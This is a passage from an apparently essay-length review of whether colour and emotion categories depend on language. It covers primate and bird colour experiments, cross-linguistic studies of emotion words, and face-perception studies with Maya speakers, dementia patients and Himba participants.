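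A task like this may measure how an animal makes decisions rather than how it groups colours, so Davidoff and Fagot ran a second test at the border between blue and purple. Six baboons and eight English speakers saw a colour for half a second and then had to pick it out of a pair. The colours in each pair were always three chart steps apart. The English speakers were right 98% of the time when the pair straddled the border and 62% of the time when it didn't. The baboons scored 62% and 55%, a difference too small to be reliable.

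The people did no better than the baboons when they had no category to help them, which suggests that the baboons weren't simply bad at the task. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues also note that a chart designed for human eyes may not space colours evenly for a baboon. Davidoff and Fagot measured the smallest differences that two baboons and two people could detect in the blue-green range. The baboons could detect differences of about a third of a chart step and the people about half, and both species found the same parts of the range harder. Neither was especially sensitive at the border between blue and green, which doesn't fit well with the view that category effects there come from sharper vision, though four individuals are too few to settle that.

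Both baboon experiments covered only a small part of the hue circle, so they would have missed any colour boundary outside that part.

### Four macaques and 64 hues

Garside and colleagues tested four adult male rhesus macaques on 64 hues from around the whole colour circle. The hues were equally light and saturated, and were evenly spaced according to CIELUV, a standard colour map in which the distance between two colours is meant to reflect how different they look.

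A monkey began each trial by looking at a small cross. A coloured disc appeared for three quarters of a second, followed by a blank grey screen for less than a second. Then four discs appeared, one identical to the first and three picked at random from the other 63 hues. The monkey chose by moving its eyes, and only the exact match earned a drink. Rewarding near misses might have strengthened a monkey's existing habits. The four animals completed 209,456 trials over 232 sessions.

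A monkey's mistakes in remembering colours can show where its colour categories are centred. Suppose it has a category centred on teal. When it has to remember a colour slightly greener than teal, its wrong choices should be shifted towards teal more often than towards still greener colours. When the colour is slightly bluer than teal, its wrong choices should also be shifted towards teal. A category centre is therefore a point on the colour wheel where errors converge from both sides. Bae and colleagues had already found this pattern when people matched remembered colours on a continuous colour wheel. The errors converged on pink, orange, green and blue.

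Garside and colleagues considered three possible outcomes in advance: the monkeys might have no categories, or four that matched red, yellow, green and blue, or four divided along the same axes as the infants' categories. The results of the first analysis fitted none of these. The errors converged on two colours, a peach and a teal, and all four monkeys showed signs of both.

That would have been a *consensus category*, one that most members of a group share, if the colour map were even. But if the map's hues were too close together around teal, neighbouring hues would look more alike there than elsewhere. A colour slightly greener than teal would then have more lookalikes towards teal than away from it, so even a monkey with no categories would make errors that lean towards teal. Garside and colleagues simulated both situations, and the standard analysis gave the same result for each.

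The two explanations predict different errors when a monkey is tested on its memory for each of two neighbouring colours. If teal and a slightly greener colour merely look alike, the monkey should choose teal after seeing the greener colour about as often as it chooses the greener colour after seeing teal. If teal is the centre of a category, the first mistake should be more common, because memories shift towards the centre. Crowding also makes memory less precise for every colour in the crowded region, so errors there are more widely spread, while a category shifts errors without spreading them.

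Garside and colleagues built a statistical model of each explanation, both with the same number of adjustable values, and a simpler model that included neither explanation. The table gives a standard score for how well each model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same column can be compared.

| Model | All four monkeys | One monkey with a possible green category | People tested by Bae and colleagues |
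|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 199,416 | 97,200 | 76,577 |
| Categories | 198,616 | 96,962 | 76,191 |
| Uneven colour map | 197,402 | 95,853 | 76,912 |

The uneven map clearly fits the four monkeys' combined data best, and it did so in all 100 repetitions of the comparison on random samples of the trials. The peach and teal categories that the monkeys seemed to share were an artefact of the map, so the monkeys had no consensus categories that the experiment could detect.

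One monkey's errors also converged on a pea green, and there they were lopsided, as they should be for a real category. Garside and colleagues call this a private category, meaning one that an individual doesn't share with its group. The result matters partly because it shows that the method can find a category when there is one. But the evidence is fairly thin. The uneven map explains most of this monkey's errors too, so the evidence for a category comes from only one stretch of the circle. The monkey also had a blind spot caused by a small lesion in its primary visual cortex. It saw the first disc and the choices on the same side of the screen, whereas the others saw them on opposite sides. The other three monkeys showed only trends towards categories of their own.

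In the human data, by contrast, the model with categories fits best. Garside and colleagues think that both explanations, categories and crowding, apply to people. Orange looks like a genuine category, for example, while the errors around blue and pink show signs of both. They also found evidence of both in two other human datasets, one of which they collected themselves.

The monkeys and people did slightly different tasks. People got no reward for exact matches, and most chose from a wheel instead of four discs. Garside and colleagues gave the four-disc version to 72 people online, whose errors converged on the same four colours, but each person completed too few trials to analyse individually. Nobody has yet collected enough data from people rewarded for every exact match. Tens of thousands of rewarded trials might conceivably eliminate a category that a monkey already had. Garside and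 colleagues answer that the rewards left the monkeys' other biases intact, and that one monkey showed a category despite the rewards.

### Why people agree and macaques do not

Garside and colleagues propose, by elimination, that language is the likely reason people share colour categories. Macaques have similar cones to ours, detect similar colour differences, and have a similarly organised visual cortex. Their memory and decision-making in visual tasks also seem similar. If vision can't explain the difference between macaques and people, language and other parts of cognition remain as possible explanations. The monkeys are unlikely to have been born with shared categories and lost them for lack of use, because they lived in social colonies with fruit and coloured toys.

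This is a reasonable inference, but the experiment didn't vary language. People also differ from macaques in going to school and living among painted and dyed objects. All the human participants spoke English, so the data can't show whether speakers of a language with other colour words would be drawn to other colours. Giving the same task to Berinmo speakers would test this more directly.

Researchers have taught some chimpanzees symbols for colours, which allows another kind of test. A chimpanzee called Ai learned symbols for the eleven basic colours and extended them to new shades much as a Western or Japanese speaker would. In 2004, Matsuno and colleagues compared a chimpanzee that had years of practice using such symbols to one that had little. After training, both matched typical colours almost perfectly, but the second was much less consistent with other shades. The symbols may have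 stabilised the first chimpanzee's categories, but it had also had far more practice with colours, and comparing only two animals cannot separate these effects.

Some of the infants' colour boundaries might reflect an unevenness in colour perception that people share with monkeys, rather than categories in the full sense. Errors in both macaques and people were biased away from the two ends of one of the axes on which the eye compares cone signals, and Skelton's infants divided colours near the same axes. Garside and colleagues suspect that the standard colour map misjudges differences between colours in that region. However, the infants could also see differences within their categories, which is evidence against explaining all the boundaries this way.

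### Colours that matter to the animal

The evidence for colour categories is better in birds and fish than in monkeys, although monkeys' colour vision is much closer to ours. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues suggest two reasons. The experiments with goldfish and birds spaced colours by how well the species itself can tell them apart. Two of the bird experiments also used colours that the animals have a reason to care about, whereas coloured discs matter to a monkey only because they might lead to a drink.

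Hanley and colleagues (2017) put painted eggs into the nests of American robins and European blackbirds, where other species sometimes lay their eggs. Robins lay blue-green eggs, and they threw out almost only the painted eggs that were browner than their own, with a sharp boundary between the eggs they kept and the eggs they rejected. If they had been rejecting any egg that looked different enough from their own, they should have thrown out bluer eggs just as readily.

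The beaks of male zebra finches range from orange to red, and females prefer the redder ones. Caves and colleagues (2018) trained females to respond to pairs of colours from this range. The steps between colours were roughly equal to a finch's eye, but the birds showed categorical perception, responding much more strongly when the two colours fell on either side of one particular point.

Birds can also see colours that no human vocabulary covers. They have a fourth type of cone, which in many species is sensitive to ultraviolet light. In field experiments published in 2020, Mary Caswell Stoddard and colleagues trained wild hummingbirds to find sugar water beside a coloured light. The birds learned to tell a mixture of ultraviolet and green from plain green, though the two lights look the same to people. This is evidence that the birds can tell such colours apart without words, but the experiments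 did not test whether they sort them into categories.

If the macaques lacked colour categories because the discs' colours weren't relevant to them, then giving colours a use should produce categories. Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026) tried this with two monkeys in *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, a conference presentation from the same research group as Garside's. Over nine years, the monkeys learned which colours went with which of twelve flat shapes. The colours were six hues, each in a lighter and a darker version. The monkeys then did a version of the matching task with 83 hues and no shapes. One completed about 75,000 trials and the other about 55,000.

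Each monkey's errors converged on four to six places, compared with two in monkeys without the training. Long experience with a few useful colours may therefore build categories that show up even in a task where those colours have no special use, but the count comes from the standard analysis, which had earlier produced a false peach category and a false teal one. When Feibes and colleagues tried to separate true categories from an uneven colour map, the result was inconclusive. They think that categories, unevenness and differences between individuals interact in some unknown way. The places also differed between the two monkeys, even after nine years of the same kind of training.

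Monkeys do learn something about colour from everyday experience. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, scanned three macaques while they looked at grey pictures of strawberries, bananas, cabbages and other familiar foods. They trained a computer program to recognise the brain activity that red, green and yellow patterns produce, then tested it on the activity recorded for the grey pictures. The program identified the food's usual colour more often than chance. The monkeys had evidently learned what colour a strawberry is without language. Knowing the colour of strawberries isn't the same as having a category of red, though. Garside's monkeys also had natural fruit around them, but they shared no colour categories.

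### Sorting colours without their names

Even if people agree on colour categories because of language, they might still be able to use the categories without it. In *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming*, Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues (2019) studied a man, known as RDS, whose stroke had largely cut off the colour areas of his brain from the language areas. He could still see colours and tell them apart well enough for the tests, but he named only 34% of coloured patches correctly, compared with 93% for people of similar age and education. He named 83% of black, white and grey patches correctly. He often worked out a colour's name from an object, reasoning for instance that a patch was the colour of blood and so must be red.

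The researchers then showed RDS two discs at a time, each divided into two colours. One disc had two shades from a single category, such as two blues, and the other had colours from different categories, such as brown and red. He had to point to the disc whose colours belonged to the same category, and nobody named a colour. He was right 80% of the time when the discs contained colours other than black, white and grey. Comparable people scored 90%, and his result was within the range of a younger group. He did much worse relative to others when he heard a colour name and had to find that colour on the same discs. He scored 76%, and nearly everyone else got everything right.

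Whether he understood the name of a disc's colour didn't predict whether he sorted that disc correctly. If he had been sorting with his remaining colour vocabulary, he should have done best on the discs whose names he understood. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues conclude that sorting colours can be independent of naming them in the adult brain.

RDS had used colour words for half a century before his stroke, so his case can't show that he would have formed the same categories without them. *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming* describes people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what things and words mean. They could tell similar colours apart but, unlike RDS, had trouble grouping different shades into categories. They kept the names of primary colours such as red and blue but lost those of secondary ones. Davidoff and Fagot also cite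 patients who, after brain damage, could neither understand colour words nor sort colours. Plausibly, sorting depends on general knowledge about colours, which RDS kept and these patients lost, and words are one way to access that knowledge.

### Forming a category and agreeing on one

The capacity to form a category doesn't need language, contrary to Premise 1, that only a vocabulary draws boundaries in a continuous domain. Zebra finches have a boundary between orange and red, and at least one macaque seems to have formed a category of green. Macaques can also learn categories that people set for them. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which cells in a monkey's visual cortex responded more categorically when the monkey was sorting colours than when it was telling them apart.

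Macaques with nearly the same eyes and visual brains, living in similar surroundings, don't seem to settle on the same colour categories, while English speakers do. Language can produce this agreement, because a child who calls a green thing blue will be corrected. But robins agree about which eggs to throw out, and finches about which beaks count as red, presumably because they inherited the boundary or all face the same problem. So animals can agree without words on a boundary that matters this much to every member of the species. Agreement on less important boundaries, such as those between coloured discs on a screen, may depend on language or on a kind of shared experience that two macaques didn't get from nine years of training.

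So premise 1 is false as it stands, but individuals may still need words to arrive at the same boundaries in a continuous domain where nothing else forces them to agree. Garside and colleagues found the green category only by looking at one monkey's errors separately, so when researchers average over a group of animals and find no categories, each animal may still have its own.

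## Emotion words across languages

The experiments on colour don't settle whether words create the divisions between emotions. If words do create them, unrelated languages should differ much more in their emotion words than in their colour words.

### Grief in Tahiti and anger on Ifaluk

In the early 1960s, the anthropologist Robert Levy spent two years in the Society Islands, which include Tahiti. According to Gizmodo's *Can you feel something if you don't have a word for it*, the people Levy studied had no word for grief. When someone they loved died, they felt the loss but said they were sick. Levy later coined the term "hypocognition" for a community's lack of a word for an experience its members have.

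Levy interpreted the Tahitians' response to the loss as grief. They may have been in the state that English speakers call grief but had no name for it, or Levy may have grouped their sickness with grief because he had the English word. An observer of the frozen mouse faces the same problem but can't ask the mouse what is wrong, as Levy could ask the Tahitians.

The Ifaluk, about 430 people on a coral atoll in Micronesia, have a word, "song", which the anthropologist Catherine Lutz translates as "justified anger" in *Situation Based Emotion Frames and the Cultural Construction of Emotions*. People are song when they hear false gossip about themselves, when a pig eats the food they have just made, or when someone refuses them a thing they had a right to ask for. Usually somebody has broken a rule, and a person can be song about a broken taboo even if it harmed nobody. Americans also get angry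 when a rule stops them from doing what they want, but on Ifaluk a person held back by a valid rule is "ngush", not song. The website Peaceful Societies adds that the Ifaluk have other words for annoyance at being sick and for the feeling that builds up when small irritations recur. English speakers could call many of these feelings anger.

Speakers of the two languages also explain emotion words differently. The Ifaluk usually define an emotion by a situation, along the lines of "emotion X is when someone steals my bananas". Lutz compares this with a study by the psychologist Joel Davitz, in which 50 Americans ticked the descriptions that fitted their experience of anger. The most popular was rising blood pressure, which 72% ticked. Lutz doesn't think the difference is absolute, since Americans can also describe the situations that make them angry. She expects many groupings of situations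 to be universal, because life in any society requires some of the same responses, such as flight.

Even the word "emotion" has no exact equivalent in many languages. Lutz reports that the Ifaluk do not distinguish emotion from thought and have no single word for either. They have two terms for inner processes, one for those that are more wilful and the other for those more closely tied to social good sense, and emotion words can go with both. Yet when Lutz gave them words to sort, they separated the emotion words from the rest, so they seem to have had a category of emotion words without a name for it.

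### Mapping words that share meanings

Cases like these depend on one observer's grasp of one language. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) looked for patterns across 2,474 languages. They used *colexification*, where a language has one word for two meanings. Their examples, in Behavioral Scientist's *Do Words for Emotions—Like “Happy” or “Fear”—Mean the Same Thing*, are Russian "ruka" (hand and arm) and English "funny" (odd and humorous).

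Jackson and colleagues treat colexification, the use of one word for two meanings, as a sign that speakers see the two meanings as similar. Persian has a word that means both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that means both grief and anxiety. Persian speakers may therefore think of grief as closer to regret, while Dargwa speakers may think of it as closer to anxiety.

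For each of 20 language families, Jackson and colleagues built a network of 24 emotion concepts. A line joins two concepts if languages in the family have one word for both, and the more languages do this, the thicker the line. Suppose six languages in an imaginary family have one word for both grief and regret, five have one for both anxiety and fear, and one has a word for both grief and anxiety. A program that finds tightly connected clusters would put grief with regret and anxiety with fear. In a second imaginary family, the thick lines might join grief to anxiety and regret to fear.

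Jackson and colleagues compared families using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of concepts fall in the same cluster in both families, corrected for chance. Identical clusters score 1, and clusters that agree no more than expected by chance score about 0. The two imaginary families score −0.5 because no pair is clustered together in both. If the second family had grouped grief with regret but left anxiety and fear on their own, the score would be 0.57.

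The average score across real families was 0.09 for emotions. Jackson and colleagues did the same analysis for colour concepts, which scored 0.35. Networks with few lines can make the scores artificially low, so they also calculated averages using only the comparisons in which the clusters agreed more than chance would predict. These were 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours. The gap remained when they used equal numbers of emotion and colour concepts.

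Anxiety was linked to fear in the Tai-Kadai family, which includes Thai, but to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese. Anger was linked to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian family, which includes Dargwa, and to hate, "bad" and "proud" in the Austronesian languages of the Pacific and Southeast Asia. Some Austronesian languages have a single word for pity and love.

Language families that were geographically closer had more similar meanings for emotion words. Jackson and colleagues think this reflects contact between neighbours and shared ancestry. The correlation between distance and similarity was −0.26, so distance accounts for only about 7% of the variation in similarity. Still, random errors in the word lists would not produce a geographical pattern.

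The languages agreed much more about broad distinctions. Jackson and colleagues had 200 people rate the emotion concepts on six scales, including valence, arousal, dominance and certainty, and used the ratings to predict which concepts would cluster together. They then left out one scale at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. On a standard measure, leaving out valence worsened the fit by 324 points on average, and leaving out arousal worsened it by 209. Leaving out any other scale worsened it by at most 36. Valence mattered most in 13 of the 19 language families they could test, and arousal in the other six.

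The raters judged the concepts by their English labels, and someone whose word for "pity" also means love may find pity less unpleasant. The words may also mean more than valence and arousal can measure. In *The relational ground of emotion*, Yardımcı (2026) reviews 57 studies and argues that some African communities locate emotion in a network of relationships rather than in an individual, which neither scale would capture. Yardımcı offers this as a theory for others to test.

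### What the translators put in

Every point in these networks has an English label, and someone had to decide which words belonged to it. For a language with few written records, the decision may have been made by one linguist who wrote "anger" beside a local word. If a list translates "song" as "anger", the word joins the same point as English "anger", and the network omits what Lutz noticed about it. Translators can also create false differences between languages. A linguist who spends little time on emotions may record one word for both grief and regret because nobody mentioned a second.

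Jackson and colleagues reply that linguists translated the colour words too, so if translation caused the variation in emotion words, colour words should vary just as much. This assumes that both sets of translations are equally reliable, but a linguist can check a word for green by pointing to a leaf and has nothing similar to point to for grief. Translators might also account for some of the geographical pattern, if people from one country described many languages in a region and used their own distinctions each time. The comparison with colour therefore makes it likely that emotion words vary more than colour words, but how much more is uncertain.

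Agreement across languages can appear much higher when speakers judge meanings themselves. A. Kimball Romney and colleagues asked Americans and Japanese people to judge how similar 15 emotion terms were. The two groups shared 66% of the structure in these judgments, and only 6% was specific to a culture. The rest came from individual differences and measurement error. But the study covered only two languages, both from wealthy industrial societies.

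### The order in which languages name emotions

In *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language*, Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison (1999) looked for an order in which languages gain emotion words, like the one Berlin and Kay proposed for colour words. They started with 25 groups of similar English words, such as "anger", "hate" and "spite", and searched dictionaries of 64 languages. They counted a language as having a group if its dictionary translated at least one of the group's words. They assumed that the groups found in every language were named first.

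On this reasoning, anger and guilt came first. Every language also had words for love, fear, joy and sadness, but Hupka and colleagues put these groups second because in some languages the word also covered another group. Disgust, surprise and envy came only in the seventh of nine stages, and relief and longing in the last.

The evidence for this order is weaker than the evidence for colour. Dani, which has two colour terms, may show what an early colour vocabulary looks like, but every language in the emotion study had at least 15 of the 25 groups, so none shows an early stage. If the order were strictly fixed, languages with the same number of groups would also all have the same groups. Apart from 17 languages that had all 25 groups, the languages had ten different totals but 46 different combinations, though some combinations differed only in which groups shared a word. Hupka and colleagues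 accept that there are exceptions. Zuni, a language of the American Southwest that was not in their sample, has a word for anger but none for guilt.

The method also makes languages look more alike than they are. Because Hupka and colleagues searched only for English groups, they could find fewer groups in another language but never different ones. Ifaluk "song" would have counted as anger, as would any of the roughly 30 Cree verbs that distinguish anger by its cause, such as an insult or a walk. They also excluded exclamations, which Zuni speakers use to express disgust and surprise. This may be why languages seem to acquire words for those emotions late.

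Hupka and colleagues suggest that people first named the emotions they most needed to talk about, starting with those that help to control other people's behaviour. They also think that emotion words probably follow different principles from the physiology of emotion. Gibson and colleagues similarly explained colour vocabularies by what people find useful to name. This explanation fits the view that emotion categories are human-selected, but a list of translations can't show whether the categories people selected already existed.

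### A vocabulary without English

In *Language and metalanguage*, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka (2009) calls the use of English emotion words as scientific terms a "roadblock" in the study of emotions. Wiltschko (2024), in *Emotions do not enter grammar because they are constructed (by grammar)*, explains one of Wierzbicka's reasons. If all humans are born with the same few emotions, it would be a strange coincidence if English had a word for each of them and other languages did not. Inventing technical terms may not help. In *Introduction*, an article on how people describe emotions through the body, Enfield and Wierzbicka (2002) argue that technical terms can be folk descriptions too.

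Wierzbicka's remedy is the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, a mini-language of simple concepts, such as good, bad, want, know, say, think and feel, that she believes every human language can express. To define an emotion word, a researcher paraphrases it in these terms. A rough paraphrase of the Ifaluk word "song" might be that someone thinks "this person did something bad, people should not do things like this" and feels something bad because of it. For "anger", the thought might be "this person did something, I don't want this". English and Ifaluk speakers could then see where the words differ without treating either word as the standard. In *On emotions and on definitions*, Wierzbicka defines the word "emotion" itself this way. She leaves open whether any emotions are universal.

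She also objects to "zoocentrism", by which she means reducing human emotions to "mammalian responses", patterns of behaviour or states of the nervous system. She thinks any account of emotion that is not based on universal human concepts will be biased towards one culture, usually an English-speaking one.

The mini-language may still depend on English concepts. It needs separate concepts of thinking and feeling, and Lutz found that the Ifaluk have no single word for either. A defender could reply that one Ifaluk word may have two meanings, as "ruka" does. That may be right, but if defenders can always explain a missing word by giving another word a second meaning, it is hard to see what could count against the claim that the concepts are universal.

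Even if the mini-language works perfectly, its definitions are still human, though no longer tied to English. Its concepts qualify because all human languages can express them, which is no evidence that they suit a mouse. The paraphrase of "song" requires a creature to think that someone did something bad, which a mouse may be unable to do. "Feels something bad" requires much less, and is close to negative valence. The mini-language could therefore help researchers identify which part of a human emotion word might apply to an animal, but they would still need evidence from the animal's behaviour and brain to find out whether it does. Wierzbicka could accept this, since she objects to reducing human emotions to behaviour and brain processes, but not to studying those processes and behaviour in mice.

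### From words to states

If word meanings are related differently in different languages, that does not show that the things named depend on words. Wang and colleagues found such differences in the basic vocabulary of 81 languages, although only one of the 207 words they started with, "fear", names an emotion. Words for nature and motion, such as "stone", matched worst across the languages, but that doesn't show that stones depend on words. The variation that Jackson and colleagues found in emotion words doesn't show that grief depends on words either.

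Wiltschko draws a stronger conclusion from grammar. Many languages have grammatical categories such as those for time and number, but Wiltschko finds none dedicated to emotion in any language, and argues that this supports the theory that emotions are constructed. However, languages do not seem to have a grammatical category for colour either, and zebra finches divide orange from red without any grammar.

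Fiske (2019), in *The Lexical Fallacy in Emotion Research*, warns against mistaking everyday words for psychological entities. People whose language has no word for grief may still grieve. Even if every language had a word for anger, people might be using it to group several different states for the same practical reasons.

Naming data are better evidence about concepts. They show which distinctions a community has found worth marking, and they suggest which meanings its speakers connect. But people may still be able to tell two things apart when their language colexifies them. Russian speakers use one word for hand and arm but know the difference, and Persian speakers may know grief from regret just as well. To find out whether people need separate words to draw a distinction, researchers have to test them on something other than vocabulary. They have done this with speakers of Yucatec Maya,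 which has no separate words for anger and disgust.

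## Telling emotions apart without words for them

Most experiments on this question show people photographs of faces. People usually find it easy to see an emotion in a face, even when the face alone gives them little information. *Language as context for the perception of emotion* (Barrett, Lindquist and Gendron, 2007) gives the example of a photograph of the American politician Jim Webb. He looks furious when the photograph is cropped to his face, but the full picture shows him celebrating an election victory.

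Barrett and colleagues propose that emotion words help resolve this ambiguity. A word such as "anger" groups many faces that don't look much alike, and when it comes to mind, even unnoticed, it narrows down what a face could mean. On this account, emotion categories are human-made. Barrett and colleagues call the strong form of linguistic relativity untenable and ask how deeply language influences perception. A word might help someone choose between interpretations of a face they have already seen, or it might change how they see the face in the first place. Lindquist and Gendron (2013) later wrote that language plays "a constitutive role in emotion perception", which suggests that words are part of seeing anger in a face.

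Sauter counts the 2007 paper among the strong Whorfian claims despite its disclaimer. In her view, words, concepts and perception are separate levels that need not match, so people could see anger and disgust as different kinds of expression while using one word for both.

### Anger and disgust in Yucatec Maya

*Categorical perception of emotional expressions does not require lexical categories* (Sauter, Le Guen and Haun, 2011) tested the two accounts against each other with speakers of German and of Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. Participants first looked at photographs of faces and said what each person was feeling. The German speakers used different words for angry and disgusted faces, while the Maya speakers used the same words for both.

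The main task used digital blends of two expressions by the same person. Participants saw one blend, which then disappeared, and had to pick it out from a pair made up of that blend and a slightly different one. The proportions in the two blends always differed by the same amount. For example, one pair might contain a face that is 60% anger and 40% disgust and another that is 40% anger and 60% disgust, while a second pair might contain faces that are 80% and 60% anger. Both pairs differ by 20 points, but only the first crosses from mainly angry to mainly disgusted.

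Earlier studies had found that people do better on pairs that cross over in this way if they have different words for the two emotions. They might be silently naming the first face, as Berinmo speakers may have named colours to remember them. If so, Maya speakers should do no better when a pair crosses from anger to disgust, because they would use the same word for both faces. But if people perceive the two expressions categorically whatever their language, Maya speakers should have the same advantage as German speakers.

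Maya speakers showed as large an advantage as German speakers. The advantage was also as large for anger and disgust as for emotions that both languages separate. According to Medical Xpress' *Understanding emotions without language* (2011), Sauter concluded that emotion categories exist "regardless of whether we have words for those feelings".

The experiment is good evidence that silent naming does not cause the effect, but weaker evidence for Sauter's conclusion about categories. Equal steps in the proportions of a blend need not look equally large. If nose wrinkles become visible only near the middle of the range, everyone will find the pairs there easier to tell apart, even someone with no category of disgust. In the study of Russian blues, the comparison with English speakers made uneven steps an unlikely explanation. Here both groups showed the advantage, so comparing them cannot rule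 out uneven steps.

Maya speakers could also have separate concepts of anger and disgust without separate words, just as English speakers had the concept of schadenfreude without a word for it. The result is therefore evidence that people don't need words to tell emotions apart, but it leaves open whether they need concepts.

### Repeating a word until it loses its meaning

Researchers can also interfere with emotion words in people who have them. If you say a word aloud over and over, it starts to sound like noise. Psychologists call this semantic satiation. *Language and the Perception of Emotion* (Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues, 2006) reports three experiments that used it with American students.

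In the first experiment, 53 students said an emotion word either 3 or 30 times, then judged whether a face matched it. That judgment requires the word, so in the second, 40 students judged whether two faces showed the same emotion. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

| Experiment and trial | After 3 repetitions | After 30 repetitions | Slowdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First: face matches the word | 1,306 | 1,362 | 56 |
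| First: face does not match | 1,334 | 1,367 | 33 |
| Second: both faces match the word | 918 | 953 | 35 |
| Second: neither face matches | 990 | 1,007 | 17 |

Lindquist and colleagues emphasise that the slowdown was statistically reliable when the word fitted the faces and unreliable when it was irrelevant. But if the students were slower because "anger" had lost its meaning, repeating "anger" should have slowed judgments of angry faces more than repeating "fear" did. The slowdowns differed in that direction, but the difference was not reliable in either experiment. Lindquist and colleagues suggest that repeating one emotion word may also weaken the meaning of related ones. Tiredness or distraction after saying the same word for about 20 seconds might also have slowed the students. Having them repeat an unrelated word, such as "car", would have tested this, and the researchers recommend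 it for future studies.

The third experiment provides better evidence against tiredness. It measured how accurately 37 students could compare two faces when given less than a second. When the repeated word fitted at least one of the faces, accuracy was about seven percentage points lower after 30 repetitions than after three. When the word fitted neither, accuracy hardly changed, and this time the difference between the two effects was reliable. However, the students were right on fewer than a third of trials overall, while guessing would have made them right on half. Many of their errors were presumably answers that came too late, so the results may reflect the students' speed more than what they saw.

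People normally process a face more easily the second time they see it. In *Emotion words shape emotion percepts*, Gendron, Lindquist and colleagues (2012) found that satiating the relevant word during the first viewing, so that "anger" had lost its meaning when someone saw a scowling face, disrupted this benefit. This result is harder to explain as a delay in reaching a decision, and it is the best evidence from satiation that words affect how people perceive a face.

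Occupying people with other words can also remove the advantage in telling apart faces on either side of a category border, as rehearsing digits did for Russian blues. But Sauter points to an experiment in which the advantage disappeared when the trials with interference were grouped in one block and survived when they were mixed with other trials. An effect on perception shouldn't depend on the order of the trials, so she thinks the words were influencing decisions.

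Attempts to create new categories with words have had mixed results. Doyle and Lindquist taught people nonsense words for unfamiliar "alien" facial expressions, which biased their memory of similar expressions they saw later. Fugate and colleagues reported that only people who had learned labels for chimpanzee expressions perceived them categorically. Sauter disputes this because people did no better on pairs from different categories than on pairs from the same one, whether or not they had learned labels.

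### Patients who lose their concepts

Satiation weakens a concept for a few seconds at most, whereas semantic dementia destroys concepts permanently. Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss*, studied three patients (EG, FZ and CP) and 44 healthy people, mostly in their seventies. Each participant sorted photographs of people scowling, pouting, smiling, wrinkling their noses, opening their eyes wide or looking neutral into as many meaningful piles as they liked.

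The healthy participants made 7.8 piles on average, and only two made fewer than six. Among the patients, EG made three, which he called "happy", "nothing" and "rough". FZ and CP each made four, and CP labelled hers "funny/happy", "regular", "not up" and "really not up at all". CP had started with three and split the negative pile when the researchers mentioned that she could check her work. The patients almost never mixed smiling faces with unpleasant ones, but they often put different unpleasant faces together. Lindquist and colleagues concluded that people can see whether a face is pleasant or unpleasant without emotion concepts, but need the concepts to see anger, fear, disgust or sadness.

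They counted a face as an error if its expression differed from the most common one in its pile. The healthy participants confused unpleasant faces with one another on 22% of the photographs. The patients did so on 47%, 44% and 36%, though the last rate, CP's, was not clearly different from the healthy one. Sauter objects that the patients may have made more errors simply because they made fewer piles, and the arithmetic supports her. There were equal numbers of six expressions, so someone who makes three piles must misplace at least half of the faces, and someone who makes four must misplace at least a third. EG's total error rate was 62%, FZ's 44% and CP's 39%, not far above those minimums.

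Further tests make it unlikely that the patients just preferred to make few piles. FZ and CP could not sort the faces by emotion when the researchers told them to make six piles, or when the researchers named the six emotions. In the first free sort, each of them had put all the faces with wrinkled noses in one pile, but when CP had to make six piles, she spread those faces over three.

EG could sort the faces, however, when the researchers started each pile with a photograph of the same woman making one of the six expressions. He then matched scowls with her scowl and pouts with her pout without a mistake. FZ and CP also improved. Lindquist and colleagues take this to show that the patients saw the differences between the faces but no longer understood what the expressions meant. This fits their claim that seeing a scowl as *anger* requires a concept. It also fits Sauter's claim that people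 can perceive expressions as different kinds without one. To group the scowls, EG had to ignore the differences between individual faces.

A man known as LEW, who had trouble naming things after a stroke, shows a similar pattern. According to Sauter, he could pick the odd one out of several expressions and judge whether two were the same as well as people normally do, but he sorted faces into piles unusually.

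Other studies of dementia make it harder to attribute such difficulties to the loss of concepts alone. Miller, Hsieh and colleagues (2011), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, gave three tests of facial emotion to 12 people with semantic dementia, 20 with Alzheimer's disease and 17 with a form of dementia that mainly affects behaviour. All three groups did about equally badly. In *A tale of two hemispheres*, people with semantic dementia recognised anger less well if the damage was mainly on the right side of the brain than if it was mainly on the left, as it was in EG, FZ and CP. This difference remained after the analysis allowed for loss of knowledge.

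### Sorting faces in Namibia and Boston

The best-known evidence that people everywhere recognise the same emotions comes from Papua New Guinea. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, members of a preliterate group there reliably recognised expressions that Americans had posed, and Americans recognised theirs. In the version of the task that Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1971, participants heard a description such as "He is looking at something which smells bad" and picked the matching face from two or three. But someone can do this by elimination, or by working out what a face would do near a bad smell, without having grouped those faces into a category before.

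Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, asked 54 Himba people from remote villages in Namibia and 67 visitors to a science museum in Boston to sort photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same way. The 36 photographs showed six African American people, each posing the same six expressions that the dementia patients saw. Half of the participants heard no emotion words. The others heard the words for the six categories at the start and again as they sorted. The Himba speak a dialect of Herero that has a word for each category.

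Without the words, the Americans' piles separated smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces but mixed pouts with wrinkled noses. The Himba participants' piles separated smiling faces, wide-eyed faces and most of the neutral ones, but not scowls, pouts or wrinkled noses. When describing their piles, the Americans used an average of 4.5 words for specific emotions, such as "sadness", and the Himba used 0.8. The Himba more often described what the people were doing, such as laughing or looking at something.

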